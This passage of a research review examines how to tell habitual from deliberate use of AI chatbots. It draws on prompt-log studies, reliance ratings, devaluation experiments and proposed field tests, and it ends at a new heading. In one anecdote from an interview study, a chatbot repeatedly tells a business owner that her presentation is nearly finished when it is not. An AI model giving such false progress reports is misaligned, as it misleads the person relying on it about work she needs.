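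Šekrst and Karlić give the example of users shortening "translate this to English" to "to English". They think users have learned that the system can work out the rest. If so, a clipped prompt reflects a sensible estimate of what the AI can do rather than a lack of thought. The analyst's bare email is raw input, but if she has just asked for a summary of the previous one, repeating the instruction would add nothing.

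The prompts from the two years also came from different people. ChatGPT gained many users in between, and the newcomers may write differently. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample linked to an online forum where people discuss prompting techniques. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn whether practice changes their prompts.

### A few phrasings for many tasks

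In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote.

Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each session and separated what the person wanted from the standing phrases around it. In "Hi, can you help me write a letter to my landlord?", the standing phrase is "Hi, can you help me", which the same person could put in front of any other task.

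To measure change, the researchers used a language model to turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 for identical texts and grows as the texts become less alike.

As people gained experience, their requests and phrasing became more like those in their own recent sessions. This trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, so it was not just a by-product of having more sessions to compare.

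The researchers then counted how many different kinds of request and phrasing each person had used so far. A phrase counted as a new kind if its distance from every earlier kind exceeded a threshold, which they set at 0.125, and they treated requests in the same way. For 2,032 regular users, who had at least ten sessions and were active over at least 15 days, the average counts after i sessions closely followed two curves:

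kinds of request = 0.645·i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing = 1.004·ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

The formulas give 4.1 kinds of request and 2.2 kinds of phrasing after 5 sessions, and 13.8 and 3.5 after 20. Those fifteen extra sessions add nearly ten kinds of request but only about one phrasing. The phrasing curve never flattens completely, but after session 20 the average user would need about 35 more sessions to add another phrasing, compared with one or two to add another kind of request.

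Some of this contrast was probably inevitable, because there are far fewer ways to say "please write" than things to write. Still, the second curve is good evidence that each person soon settles on two to four ways of asking.

Different people settle on different phrases. The average distance between two users' phrases stayed at about 0.156, while one person's phrases in consecutive sessions differed by only 0.08 to 0.11. Because one person's fixed phrase may be two words long and another's a courteous paragraph, researchers have to detect habitual use by comparing people's prompts with their own earlier ones, rather than by looking for a single habitual style.

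People whose phrasing varied more in their first four sessions went on using the service for longer. Each additional 0.01 in the average distance between the phrases of those sessions was associated with 5.6% more days of use. Anyone who took repetitive early prompts as a sign of a growing habit would therefore tend to pick out people who were about to leave.

### Does "please" disappear?

One user in Zhu and colleagues' data closely fits the original hypothesis. In the first of seven sessions, this person wrote "Please" before asking for a Python program. By the last few sessions, they were typing bare requests followed by instructions such as "simple words only in 60 words".

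Of 1,911 users, 318 wrote "please" at least once in their first five sessions. Those users included it in 29% of their later opening prompts, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. The same ratio for the letter "b", an arbitrary piece of text used as a baseline, was 2.2.

Zhu and colleagues argue that early prompts shape later ones, and that the result is not just due to some people being more polite. They base this on a statistical model in which early use of "please" still had a large effect after giving each user a personal baseline. But whether someone wrote "please" in the first five sessions is itself a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't fully separate the influence of early prompts from lasting politeness, which would produce the same pattern.

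The same model provides a better test of whether people become blunter. The odds that a person would write "please" hardly changed from one session to the next, and if anything rose very slightly. Over ten sessions, the odds of "can you" fell by about 2% and those of "hi" by about 6%. These changes are small, so the drop in courtesies between 2023 and 2025 may come more from new users than from existing users becoming less polite, although the two studies cover different periods and platforms.

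A new model seems to disrupt people's phrasing more than practice does. WildChat added GPT-4 six months after it began offering GPT-3.5, and 246 people had more than three sessions with each. Their last few phrases with GPT-3.5 were nearly identical to one another, but their first few with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's phrases differ from session to session. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration, which would make sense if the old model was part of the context that triggered the old phrase.

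People who chose to try GPT-4 may have had new tasks in mind for it. The researchers also compared people's new phrases with their old ones but not with each other, so these people may have switched from one fixed phrase to another without much experimenting. Comparing them with people who stayed with GPT-3.5 would help rule out changes in wording that would have happened anyway.

### Copilot users who hardly changed

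WildChat's users were also unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that they most resembled the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so colleagues who share an office network may look like one person, and someone who uses the chatbot at home and at work may look like two. Some of its prompts come from programs that send the same template repeatedly, which would look like extremely uniform writing, though the worst of this came after the period Zhu and colleagues studied.

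Hicke and Tomlinson's main data cover 11,905 apparently new Copilot users who started between April and September 2024. The sample includes roughly equal numbers of people who were active on one day, two days, and so on up to 50 or more. The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

With practice, individual Copilot users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by average sentence length. The change across all users over the same months was about three times as large, because people who joined later wrote differently from those who had joined earlier. The differences between light and heavy users were larger still, about ten times the change within individuals, and heavy users already wrote longer sentences in their first conversations.

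This is good evidence against using short sentences to identify frequent users, but weaker evidence about whether people write less themselves, since pasted text may affect the measure. If someone stops typing instructions and pastes in a lease, the average sentence gets longer even though they wrote nothing. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that people could have changed in opposite directions, which averages might not show.

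They found a clearer change in what people used Copilot for. A language model sorted the conversations into nine purposes, such as summarising or looking up a fact, and thirty subject areas. Between the first and last quarters, the number of different purposes and subjects per person fell by about 10% to 30%.

This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' data, where people kept adding new kinds of request at a steady rate, because people can keep bringing new material to a shrinking set of purposes. Zhu and colleagues' count is a running total, so it can never fall, and their categories are much finer. They would probably count summarising a lease and summarising a blood test as two kinds of request, while Hicke and Tomlinson would count both as summarising. The platform may also matter, because light and moderate users of WildChat used it for a wider range of purposes over time.

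A narrowing range of purposes could equally be a sign of habit or of learning. If the analyst pastes in every email out of habit but no longer tries the chatbot on anything else, her range will narrow. But someone who asks for three pictures and dislikes them all has a good reason to stop asking for pictures. Hicke and Tomlinson describe the change as a shift from exploration to exploitation, in which people stop experimenting and stick with certain uses. This shift could happen with or without any loss of deliberation.

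### Why people write less

Interviews can provide some of people's reasons for writing less, which chat histories don't contain. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults an AI system for emotional support and followed them for 14 days. In each of the 1,093 sessions, a participant typed or spoke about something that had happened, then discussed it with the system.

The descriptions became 3.37% shorter each day, and participants' messages during the discussion 4.30% shorter. At these rates, they were about 36% and 43% shorter, respectively, by the last day. Participants had about as many sessions a day as before, and their average rating of the system's helpfulness rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

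People may shorten their prompts for reasons other than habit, though on a graph the change would look like a habit taking hold. In the interviews, nine participants described adapting how they wrote or talked to the system. One tried to use as few words as possible without losing the context, and another kept the opening short because the system would ask follow-up questions anyway. These two had thought about how to use the system and become better at it. A third shared less because the advice had become repetitive, which is closer to giving up than to forming a habit.

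The steady number of sessions doesn't show whether use became habitual, because Quan and colleagues paid participants up to $80 and scheduled a check-in every morning and evening. The system also stored notes on earlier sessions, so participants had less background to repeat in their prompts, although many complained that it forgot things. Prompt length is therefore a poor marker of habit, even when researchers follow the same person over time.

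### A fixed phrase can follow a fresh decision

A more basic problem with inferring habit from wording is that a fixed phrase is evidence of a habit in how a person words a request once they are consulting the AI, not in how they start consulting it. Either can be automatic without the other, as in Gardner and colleagues' example of the shower.

A person can use the same wording in every prompt and still decide each time whether to consult the AI. A solicitor might always type "Check this clause for ambiguity", but only after deciding that a clause is risky enough to need checking. Similarly, ending every email with "Kind regards" wouldn't mean that she sends her emails without thinking. The analyst, on the other hand, may turn to the chatbot automatically whenever she gets stuck on a report, but write a different prompt each time because she is stuck on something different.

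People can change how they phrase their prompts while continuing to consult an AI. The 246 people who moved to GPT-4 did both, though the researchers had selected only people who continued.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their logs whether people consciously chose to be efficient or unconsciously failed to discover better ways of asking. The logs are even less useful for determining whether people decided to consult the AI or did so out of habit, because an opening prompt exists only after someone has turned to the AI.

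A fixed phrase is more informative when it doesn't suit the task. If the analyst asks for "a summary in three bullet points" of an email that says only "Thanks, received", she evidently did not adjust the request to the email, and may not have read it. Unlike repetition alone, this mismatch is a sign of low sensitivity to benefit. She could still be following a rule she adopted on purpose, or using a shortcut that inserts the phrase.

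### People who say they depend on AI

Some users tell the chatbot that they rely on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such statements in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied whether AI can distort people's beliefs, values and actions, and treated "reliance and dependency" as one of four factors that might make such distortion more likely.

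To protect privacy, they used Claude models to read the conversations. A smaller model first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe reliance. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation "mild" when a person rated it "none", and the two would still count as a match.

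Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in its summary of the research that about 1 conversation in 150 showed mild reliance, 1 in 450 to 500 moderate reliance, and 1 in 2,500 severe reliance, or about 0.9% of conversations in total. In the severe group, people said things such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asked whether to shower or eat first.

The 0.9% figure measures dependence and should not be treated as an estimate of how common AI habits are. The rating model is instructed to focus on what happens when the AI is unavailable, and to require evidence from what the user says or does in the conversation. A person who consults Claude about every area of life but functions normally without it is rated "none". This is a reasonable way to define dependence, but the analyst would also be rated "none", since she could manage without the chatbot and has never told it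 otherwise.

The model also rated each conversation separately. Some examples in its instructions describe long-term patterns, such as a user who discusses the same relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. A model given only one of those conversations can detect the pattern only if the user mentions it. If the analyst started a new conversation for each email, her forty emails a day would look like forty ordinary requests for a summary.

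The instructions' description of mild reliance includes turning to the AI before trying alone, which is the closest they come to describing a habit of consulting it. One example is a person studying for medical exams who has noticed the pattern, says "I default to asking you now" and worries about having to sit the exam without the AI.

People have to notice their dependence before they can tell a chatbot about it, so stated dependence is nearly the opposite of tacit reliance. A search for such statements will mostly find people whose reliance is no longer tacit and will miss those who have never thought about it.

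Noticing a habit doesn't end it. Someone studying for exams may notice the habit and still open the chatbot automatically the next evening. A statement about the habit may also mark the moment when the person first notices it, for example after an outage. Researchers could then look through that person's earlier conversations for signs of the habit.

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of AI companions, also avoids treating heavy use as a problem in itself.

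The paper, published in 2026, instead defines overreliance on a companion by patterns in the conversation, such as use that becomes compulsive or excludes other people. These patterns may identify users in trouble, but they are less likely to identify someone like the analyst, who feels no compulsion and confides in her colleagues as much as before.

### Wording worth testing

To find out which features of prompts reveal a habit of consulting, researchers need an independent measure of whether the person decided to ask. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* is a useful model because it links people's logged actions to a separate measure of how much they overrelied. A chatbot could ask people, just after they send a prompt, whether they had considered doing the task without it. Researchers could then see which wording tends to go with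 the answer "no". The question would have to be rare, since it would make people more deliberate.

The most promising candidates concern what the person did before asking, more than style:

- **Bare requests for the answer.** Someone who asks for a hint, or for a check of one step, has thought about what kind of help they need. "Just give me the answer" contains no sign of this, and may also be worse for learning. But it is a sensible request from someone who is in a hurry or doesn't need to understand the answer.
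- **No mention of an own attempt.** "I've tried restarting it" and "here is my draft" are fairly good evidence that the person made an attempt first. Leaving this out is weaker evidence that they didn't, because many people wouldn't think to mention it.
- **Raw input at the start of a conversation.** Later in a conversation, earlier messages can make the instruction obvious. In an opening message they can't, though a saved instruction or the chatbot's memory of past conversations might.
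- **A stock phrase that doesn't suit the task.** The request for three bullet points about a two-word email is an example.
- **Questions the person has already answered.** If the analyst explained "subrogation" in a draft she pasted in last week, her history contains evidence that she knew the term before she asked what it meant.

Each of these is more useful for tracking changes in one person than for comparing different people. If someone used to paste in their own drafts and now pastes in only the assignment, the missing draft means more than it would for someone who never included one. Researchers should also compare prompts for similar tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that people phrase requests for emotional support very differently from their other requests, so a user who starts asking about a divorce may seem to have changed style when only the subject has changed.

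Researchers also need to know how common a feature is among people who decide each time whether to consult an AI. A missing "please" would be a nearly useless sign of habit on its own, because 89% of the requests in Šekrst and Karlić's 2025 sample contained no courtesies. If most deliberate users also leave their own attempts out of their prompts, the second candidate on the list will have the same weakness.

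## Telling a habit from a sensible rule

Quick prompts, stock phrases and questions about familiar tasks can all come from a rule that someone adopted for good reasons. Suppose Helen, a tax adviser with twenty years' experience, spends a month answering every client question twice, once alone and once with an AI. Her answers with the AI are usually better, so she decides to consult it every time. Her colleague Tom has never made such a comparison and pastes in each question just because it has arrived.

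By June, Tom's and Helen's logs look the same. Both consult the AI within seconds, use the same wording each time and never skip a question. A questionnaire might not tell them apart either, because Helen could truthfully say that she no longer thinks about whether to ask. The difference should appear if the AI stopped being useful. Helen would then have a reason to drop her rule, while each new question would still cue Tom to consult the AI.

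### Taking away the reward

Psychologists use the same idea in the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets.

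The experimenters withhold the pellets because a rat that received one and disliked it could learn during the test to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat will press less only if it connects the lever with them and no longer wants them. Rats with moderate training press less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing, which suggests that the lever and its surroundings now trigger their pressing directly.

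Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) distinguish habits of this kind from automatic behaviour that depends on a goal. Helen's behaviour depends on a goal. She may ask the AI without thinking about it, but only as long as she believes it improves her answers.

### Five failed attempts with people

Researchers have struggled to show that practice has the same effect on people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in 31 participants, who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they had had enough. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues later failed to demonstrate an effect of training in any of five experiments.

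In two of the experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid a mild electric shock or an unpleasant noise. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, or removed one earpiece, which made one pedal pointless. People pressed that pedal 74% less in the shock experiment and 79% less in the noise experiment. Those who had practised much more did not reliably keep pressing it for longer.

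In another experiment, 43 people learned which key to press for each of four symbols to win coins. They practised two of the symbols 32 times each and the other two 160 times each. When some of the coins began to lose them points, they held back about equally well after either amount of practice.

The remaining two experiments repeated Tricomi's, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the one-day group averaged 2,105 presses during training and the three-day group averaged 11,407. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups cut back on pressing for it to a similar degree.

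The Amsterdam participants also answered the four SRBAI items about their key presses. The three-day group scored higher (4.31 against 3.51), but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed most clearly on the item about not having to "consciously remember", which had confused the most students in Gardner and Tang's study.

In all five experiments, some people kept responding when it was no longer worthwhile, so the results don't rule out habits. They show only that more practice did not make this persistence more common. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people in a quiet laboratory can deliberately override a habit, or that a few days of training are too few to form one. They also cite a field experiment on an everyday habit, eating popcorn at the cinema. In a cinema, people with a stronger habit ate more popcorn even when it was stale, but in a meeting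 room the strength of their habit made no such difference.

More recent results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on their own phones did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive, even though they had practised more. If AI use is similar, some of the heaviest users may be among the most deliberate. A related test, the degraded contingency test, reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) concluded that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

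People may also keep responding because they still want the reward. Two other teams that repeated Tricomi's experiment found that most participants did not adjust after the snacks were devalued, and concluded that one day of training had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) challenge this conclusion in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later, for example. They replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued reward meant a loss, and most of their 107 students then adjusted. Those who seemed to act out of habit had more often misunderstood the change. In the two earlier teams' data, participants also seemed more habitual where devaluation had worked less well.

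The same problem would arise with AI. If Tom's AI gets worse and he keeps asking it, he may be acting out of habit, or he may not have noticed. Researchers therefore have to check what each person believes about the AI after the change.

### Habits under time pressure

If people can override their habits, giving them less time to respond might reveal those habits. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019, as described in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023). Participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

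When forced to respond very quickly, people with four days of practice pressed the old keys more often than people with little practice. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did not differ. The old response seems to have been ready in both cases, but with more time people could replace it with the right one.

Several teams have since found the same effect of time pressure, but it may depend on changing the correct response rather than the value of the reward. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, with 1,440 trials per person. They then told one group that some of the correct responses had changed, and the other that one of the rewards had lost its value. For the second group, they calculated

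habit index = 1 − (share of responses when the reward has value − share when it has none)

The index is 0 for someone who always responds for the valuable reward and never for the worthless one, and 1 for someone who responds equally often for both. It fell only from 0.38 with the least time to prepare to about 0.32 with the most. In the group with changed responses, a similar index fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. Even with half a second or less to prepare, people held back on about 83% of the trials where the reward had no value. Deciding not to act may be easier under time pressure than replacing one action with another.

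Rafei and colleagues had no group with minimal training, so some of the fast errors could be ordinary mistakes. The result is still a reason to doubt that time pressure alone would expose a habit of consulting an AI, because the choice is often whether to ask at all. People also have longer to reconsider, since writing prompts took an average of 49 seconds per task in the second of Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments. A habit might therefore be easier to see in how often people open the chatbot than in how often they send a prompt.

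### When asking is worth it

To run a devaluation test on AI use, researchers need to know when consulting the AI is worthwhile. A simple rule for deliberate use is to consult it when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

Here p₁ is the chance of success with the AI, p₀ is the chance of success alone, V is the value of success, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose a mistake in a letter takes the insurance analyst an hour to fix. For an unusual claim, she has an 80% chance of getting the letter right alone and a 95% chance with the chatbot. Asking saves her 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes on average, so she should ask if doing so takes less time than that. For a one-sentence confirmation, her chances are 99% alone and 99.5% with the chatbot. Asking now saves her an average of 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, and the request could easily take her longer than that.

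Writing a prompt and reading the answer takes effort, but the AI can save more effort than that, even on an easy task. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 836 people to do short tasks either alone or with a chatbot. On easy tasks the chatbot saved no time, but across all tasks it lowered the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Someone who asks for help with an easy email may therefore be making a reasonable choice. In another of their experiments, people chose whether to use AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort. The randomized comparison is better evidence of the chatbot's effect on effort, because people who choose AI may find the tasks harder to begin with.

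Sensitivity to benefit is how strongly a person's rate of consulting the AI changes with the difference between the two sides of the rule. The simplest measure is the person's consultation rate on tasks where consulting is worthwhile, minus their rate on other tasks.

Researchers should calculate this measure twice, once with the actual benefit and once with the benefit the person expects. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that whether people offload work depends on the benefit they perceive and their confidence in their own ability. But people in Yu and colleagues' second experiment overestimated the time AI would save because they misjudged how long tasks would take with it, rather than without it. If someone's use follows their expectations but not the actual benefit, they have probably misjudged the AI. If it follows neither, habit becomes a more plausible explanation.

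### Fifty hard tasks and fifty easy ones

Suppose two people each have 50 hard tasks and 50 easy ones, and asking the AI is worthwhile for every hard task and no easy one. The second person's figures are averages over several such sets of 100 tasks.

| | Hard tasks with AI | Easy tasks with AI | Total out of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user, January | 80% | 10% | 45 | 70 points |
| First user, June | 90% | 70% | 80 | 20 points |
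| Second user | 95% | 15% | 55 | 80 points |

Between January and June, the first user's total rises from 45 consultations to 80. Thirty of the 35 extra consultations are for easy tasks, where asking isn't worth it. The gap in consultation rates between hard and easy tasks falls from 70 percentage points to 20, so the AI's usefulness now makes much less difference to whether this person asks. A score calculated like Rafei and colleagues' habit index rises from 0.30 to 0.80.

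The second user consults the AI more often than the first did in January but has the largest gap of all, so this use is probably deliberate. A count of prompts would wrongly make the second user look closer to a habit than the first was in January.

A large gap doesn't prove deliberation, however, because difficulty can be a cue. If the second user opens the chatbot automatically whenever a task feels hard, the figures could be the same. To distinguish habit from deliberation, researchers would have to make the AI less useful for hard tasks while keeping the tasks just as hard. A deliberate user should then ask less, but someone who responds automatically to feeling stuck might not.

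A small gap has other explanations too. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between harder and easier tasks was 19 points, compared with 26 in a separate group's predictions. The 19-point gap is close to the invented user's gap in June, but even the harder tasks took less than five minutes, so people had less difference in benefit to respond to.

Some young adults in Milton and colleagues' study gave accounts that suggest low sensitivity. They associated dependence with using chatbots in many settings, whether or not it was appropriate, and people around dependent users remembered being told to just "ask ChatGPT". But participants also described choosing AI to finish repetitive work quickly. Researchers would need to compare each person's use across tasks to know which description fits better.

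### The case for always asking

Deciding whether to ask takes time and attention too, and someone who stops to decide before every task may lose more than they gain. Suppose asking isn't worthwhile for a share q of tasks, and each unnecessary question wastes an average of w seconds. If deciding takes d seconds per task, always asking costs less than deciding each time when

q × w < d

In Yu and colleagues' second experiment, easy tasks took about 10 seconds longer with AI. If half of a person's tasks are easy, always asking wastes an average of 5 seconds per task. A person who needs more than 5 seconds to decide whether to ask would therefore save time by always asking, even if they would have decided correctly every time. Always asking makes even more sense for Helen, because the AI helps with all but a few of her questions.

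By the same calculation, if 20 of the analyst's 40 daily emails are too short to need a summary, and each unnecessary summary wastes 10 seconds, she loses about three minutes a day. That is minor compared with any effect on her skills or her attention to what the emails say.

Habits can also serve a person's goals. Kool et al. (2018) describe someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, then uses them to plan the best route home. Likewise, a programmer might always ask an AI to look for security flaws before releasing code, then think hard about each one it finds. The habit would make the programmer less likely to forget the check on a busy day.

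The important question about a standing rule is whether the person would change it if it stopped helping. Wyckmans, Chatard and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Habitual Routines and Automatic Tendencies Differential Roles in Alcohol Misuse Among Undergraduates*. They define routines as purposeful behaviors that people update when the expected result fails to appear, and automatic responses as behaviors that depend on cues rather than on the usefulness of the result. They did not test these definitions. A routine can also become automatic over time, so Helen might adopt her rule for good reasons in March and be unable to follow a better one by December.

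Another objection is that sensitivity to benefit will become harder to measure as AI improves. If the AI is more likely to succeed and asking takes less effort, more tasks pass the test for deliberate use. With a good enough AI, the first user's 70% on easy tasks could be a better choice than the earlier 10%. If asking were worthwhile for every task, even a perfectly deliberate person would always ask, and there would be no tasks where asking isn't worthwhile to use for comparison.

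Better models alone won't bring this about, because much of the time and effort of asking goes into writing prompts and reading answers. In the study with randomly assigned chatbot use, the model responded in only 2.9 seconds on average. Even a perfect model would waste the analyst's time if describing a one-sentence letter took longer than writing it. Software that summarised every email before she opened it would remove that work, but she would no longer be asking for anything, so researchers could study only whether she accepted the summaries out of habit.

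Tasks that people do for practice remain an exception, however good the AI becomes. A student who asks for a finished essay may get a better one but lose the practice in writing that was the reason for the assignment. The rule for deliberate use then needs another term:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c + L

where L is the value of the practice the person would lose. L depends on the request as well as the task. *Designing Against Deskilling* points out that asking how to approach a problem leaves the practice intact, while asking for the complete solution removes much of it. Practice tasks could therefore remain useful for measuring sensitivity to benefit, provided that the person wants to learn. A student who only wants to pass the course may have weighed the loss and accepted it.

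### Fifty-one daily users

Interviews with regular users give some support to the view that persistent use is a considered choice. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded examples of their use in a video diary, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve also took part in later interviews.

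The most common experience was a greater sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself. People linked this to sustained use and gave examples such as repairing a door, speaking more confidently at work and understanding a child's autism diagnosis.

Mistakes by the AI rarely led these people to use it less. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and repeatedly got replies that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she still didn't have it, so she made it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her much more in other ways. A salesman said AI was worth the risk if errors were rare and would do little harm. This is close to the rule for deliberate use, which is to weigh the chance of success against what is at stake.

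Beacock and colleagues interpret such accounts as evidence that people weigh benefits against drawbacks. That is reasonable, since one bad answer should hardly change the expected benefit of a tool that has helped hundreds of times. Continuing to use the tool after an isolated error is therefore much weaker evidence of habit than a rat continuing to press a lever for food it no longer wants.

But the interviews can't establish that people weigh anything when they open the chatbot. Mazar and Wood found that people tend to overlook habit when they explain their own behaviour, so someone who uses AI out of habit could still sincerely describe its benefits. One participant saw broad benefits in AI and was pleased with how it helped him analyse data, but he also recalled having to resist the urge to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, where it would hardly help.

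The researchers recruited daily users, so the study excluded people who had given up chatbots after a serious mistake. Google funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that some of the perceived gains may be illusory. The study is good evidence that frequent users have reasons they find convincing, but weak evidence about what prompts each use.

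### Four feasible tests

Researchers could test AI habits more directly by making it less worthwhile to consult the AI and recording what people do next. They could introduce a delay, provide a worse model, use an outage, or give people tasks they have already mastered. They should compare each person's AI use with their earlier use, and ask people afterwards whether they noticed the change and how useful they expected the AI to be.

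An employer could add 30 seconds to every answer on randomly chosen days and tell staff that morning. People who weigh the benefit of asking should ask less on those days, especially about tasks where the AI helps only a little. If the first user still asks about 70% of the easy tasks, habit becomes a more likely explanation. This test works only if the delay is a real inconvenience, and a person who answers another email while waiting may lose almost no time.

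Researchers could lower the chance of success with the AI by giving Helen and Tom, for one day, a model that performs badly on cross-border tax. They would show the two some of its mistakes and ask them to work on practice cases. Helen should stop consulting it about cross-border cases but may continue with others, while Tom may go on pasting in everything. As with the rats, their first few attempts are the most informative, because each bad answer gives them another chance to learn that asking no longer helps.

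Consulting a chatbot has no benefit during an outage, so researchers could count how often people try to open it after learning that it is unavailable. Trying once an hour may be a sensible way to check whether it is working again, but trying at the start of every new task looks more like a response to a cue. How well people work during the outage is a separate question from whether they have a habit. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that declines in later performance and persistence were concentrated among people who had used AI to get direct solutions. Such declines are evidence about skill and motivation, and could follow deliberate use as well as habitual use.

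Researchers could test for habit by mixing a few very easy tasks, which they know the person can do without the AI, into an ordinary day's work. This is probably the easiest test to run, because nobody has to slow down or weaken a system that people need. The tasks should be short and mistakes should matter little, so that people have no good reason to consult the AI.

Researchers could run any of these tests while people are busy with something else. De Wit and colleagues suggest that distraction might expose habits that people can otherwise override. A tight deadline would be a poor substitute for distraction, because it also changes how much the AI's help is worth.

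Continued use would be easier to interpret than stopping. If Tom knows that the AI has become useless for a task, has no other reason to consult it and still does so, he is probably acting out of habit. If he stops, he may never have had a habit, or he may be overriding one because the researchers have drawn his attention to it. Logs could help separate these possibilities by recording when people open the chatbot and close it without sending anything, since on a normal day they might have sent a prompt.

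### Comparing the indicators

No single indicator can establish that consulting an AI has become a habit, and frequency is especially weak evidence. In a survey of 533 Americans reported in *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially associated with automaticity and routine*, Ersche, Ward and colleagues (2019) found that how often people did something explained only about 15% of the variation in their answers about automaticity. A stronger case would combine several indicators with different weaknesses, such as quick prompts, similar use on hard and easy tasks, and continued use after people know it has become less helpful.

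| Indicator | What it detects | What else could produce it | Support for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of asking "without thinking" | Felt automaticity | Faulty memory or a misunderstood question | Weak: AI questionnaires mostly cover other things, such as distress and trust |
| Many prompts | Amount of use | A heavy workload or an employer's rule | Good for amount, poor for habit |
| Looking up known answers | Asking with little benefit | Double-checking or misjudging the time saved | Moderate: experiments confirm the behaviour but not its cause |
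| Asking about mastered tasks | Asking with little need for help | Saving effort or catching slips | Weak: evidence from one programming course and an analogy with GPS |
| A prompt within seconds of starting | No attempt at the task beforehand | Practised judgement or an earlier decision | Weak: easy to log but hard to interpret |
| Use that context predicts | Possible cues | A fixed timetable | Indirect: studies of gym visits, handwashing and social media |
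| A stock phrase that doesn't suit the task | Little attention to the task when asking | A saved shortcut | Weak: studies document fixed phrases, but not this mismatch |
| Pasting an answer before reading it | A possible habit of accepting | Reading it later or needing only one line | Weak: one experiment linked frequent copying to overreliance, but did not test reading time |
| A small gap between hard and easy tasks | Low sensitivity to benefit | A standing rule or mistaken expectations | Moderate: chatbot experiments measured the gap, but not automaticity |
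| Asking after a known fall in benefit | Use that no longer depends on benefit | Doubt about the change or another reason to ask | Indirect: clear results in rats, mixed results in people |

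## What habitual use does to skills

Someone can have a strong habit of consulting an AI and still keep her skills. If the insurance analyst pastes in forty emails a day but spends her afternoons reading and writing without help, she may not lose any skill. To find out how the habit affects her skills, researchers have to test what she can do without the chatbot. She could do worse in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

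| Outcome | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | The analyst used to find the real request in a long email, and now misses it | Tests of unaided work before and after a period of AI use, with a comparison group that did not use AI |
| Never acquiring it | A trainee who has always had the chatbot never learns to find the request | Beginners who learn with or without AI at random, then take a test without it |
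| Giving up sooner | The analyst could find the request but stops reading halfway | A count of abandoned tasks, kept separate from wrong answers |
| Losing confidence | The analyst finds the request but doubts her own reading | People's estimates of their ability over time, compared with their unaided scores |

"Deskilling" properly refers only to the first outcome. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, defines it as a decline in clinicians' existing abilities caused by automation reducing their independent practice. An experiment with beginners can't demonstrate deskilling in this sense because they haven't yet acquired the skill.

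### Fractions after the chatbot has gone

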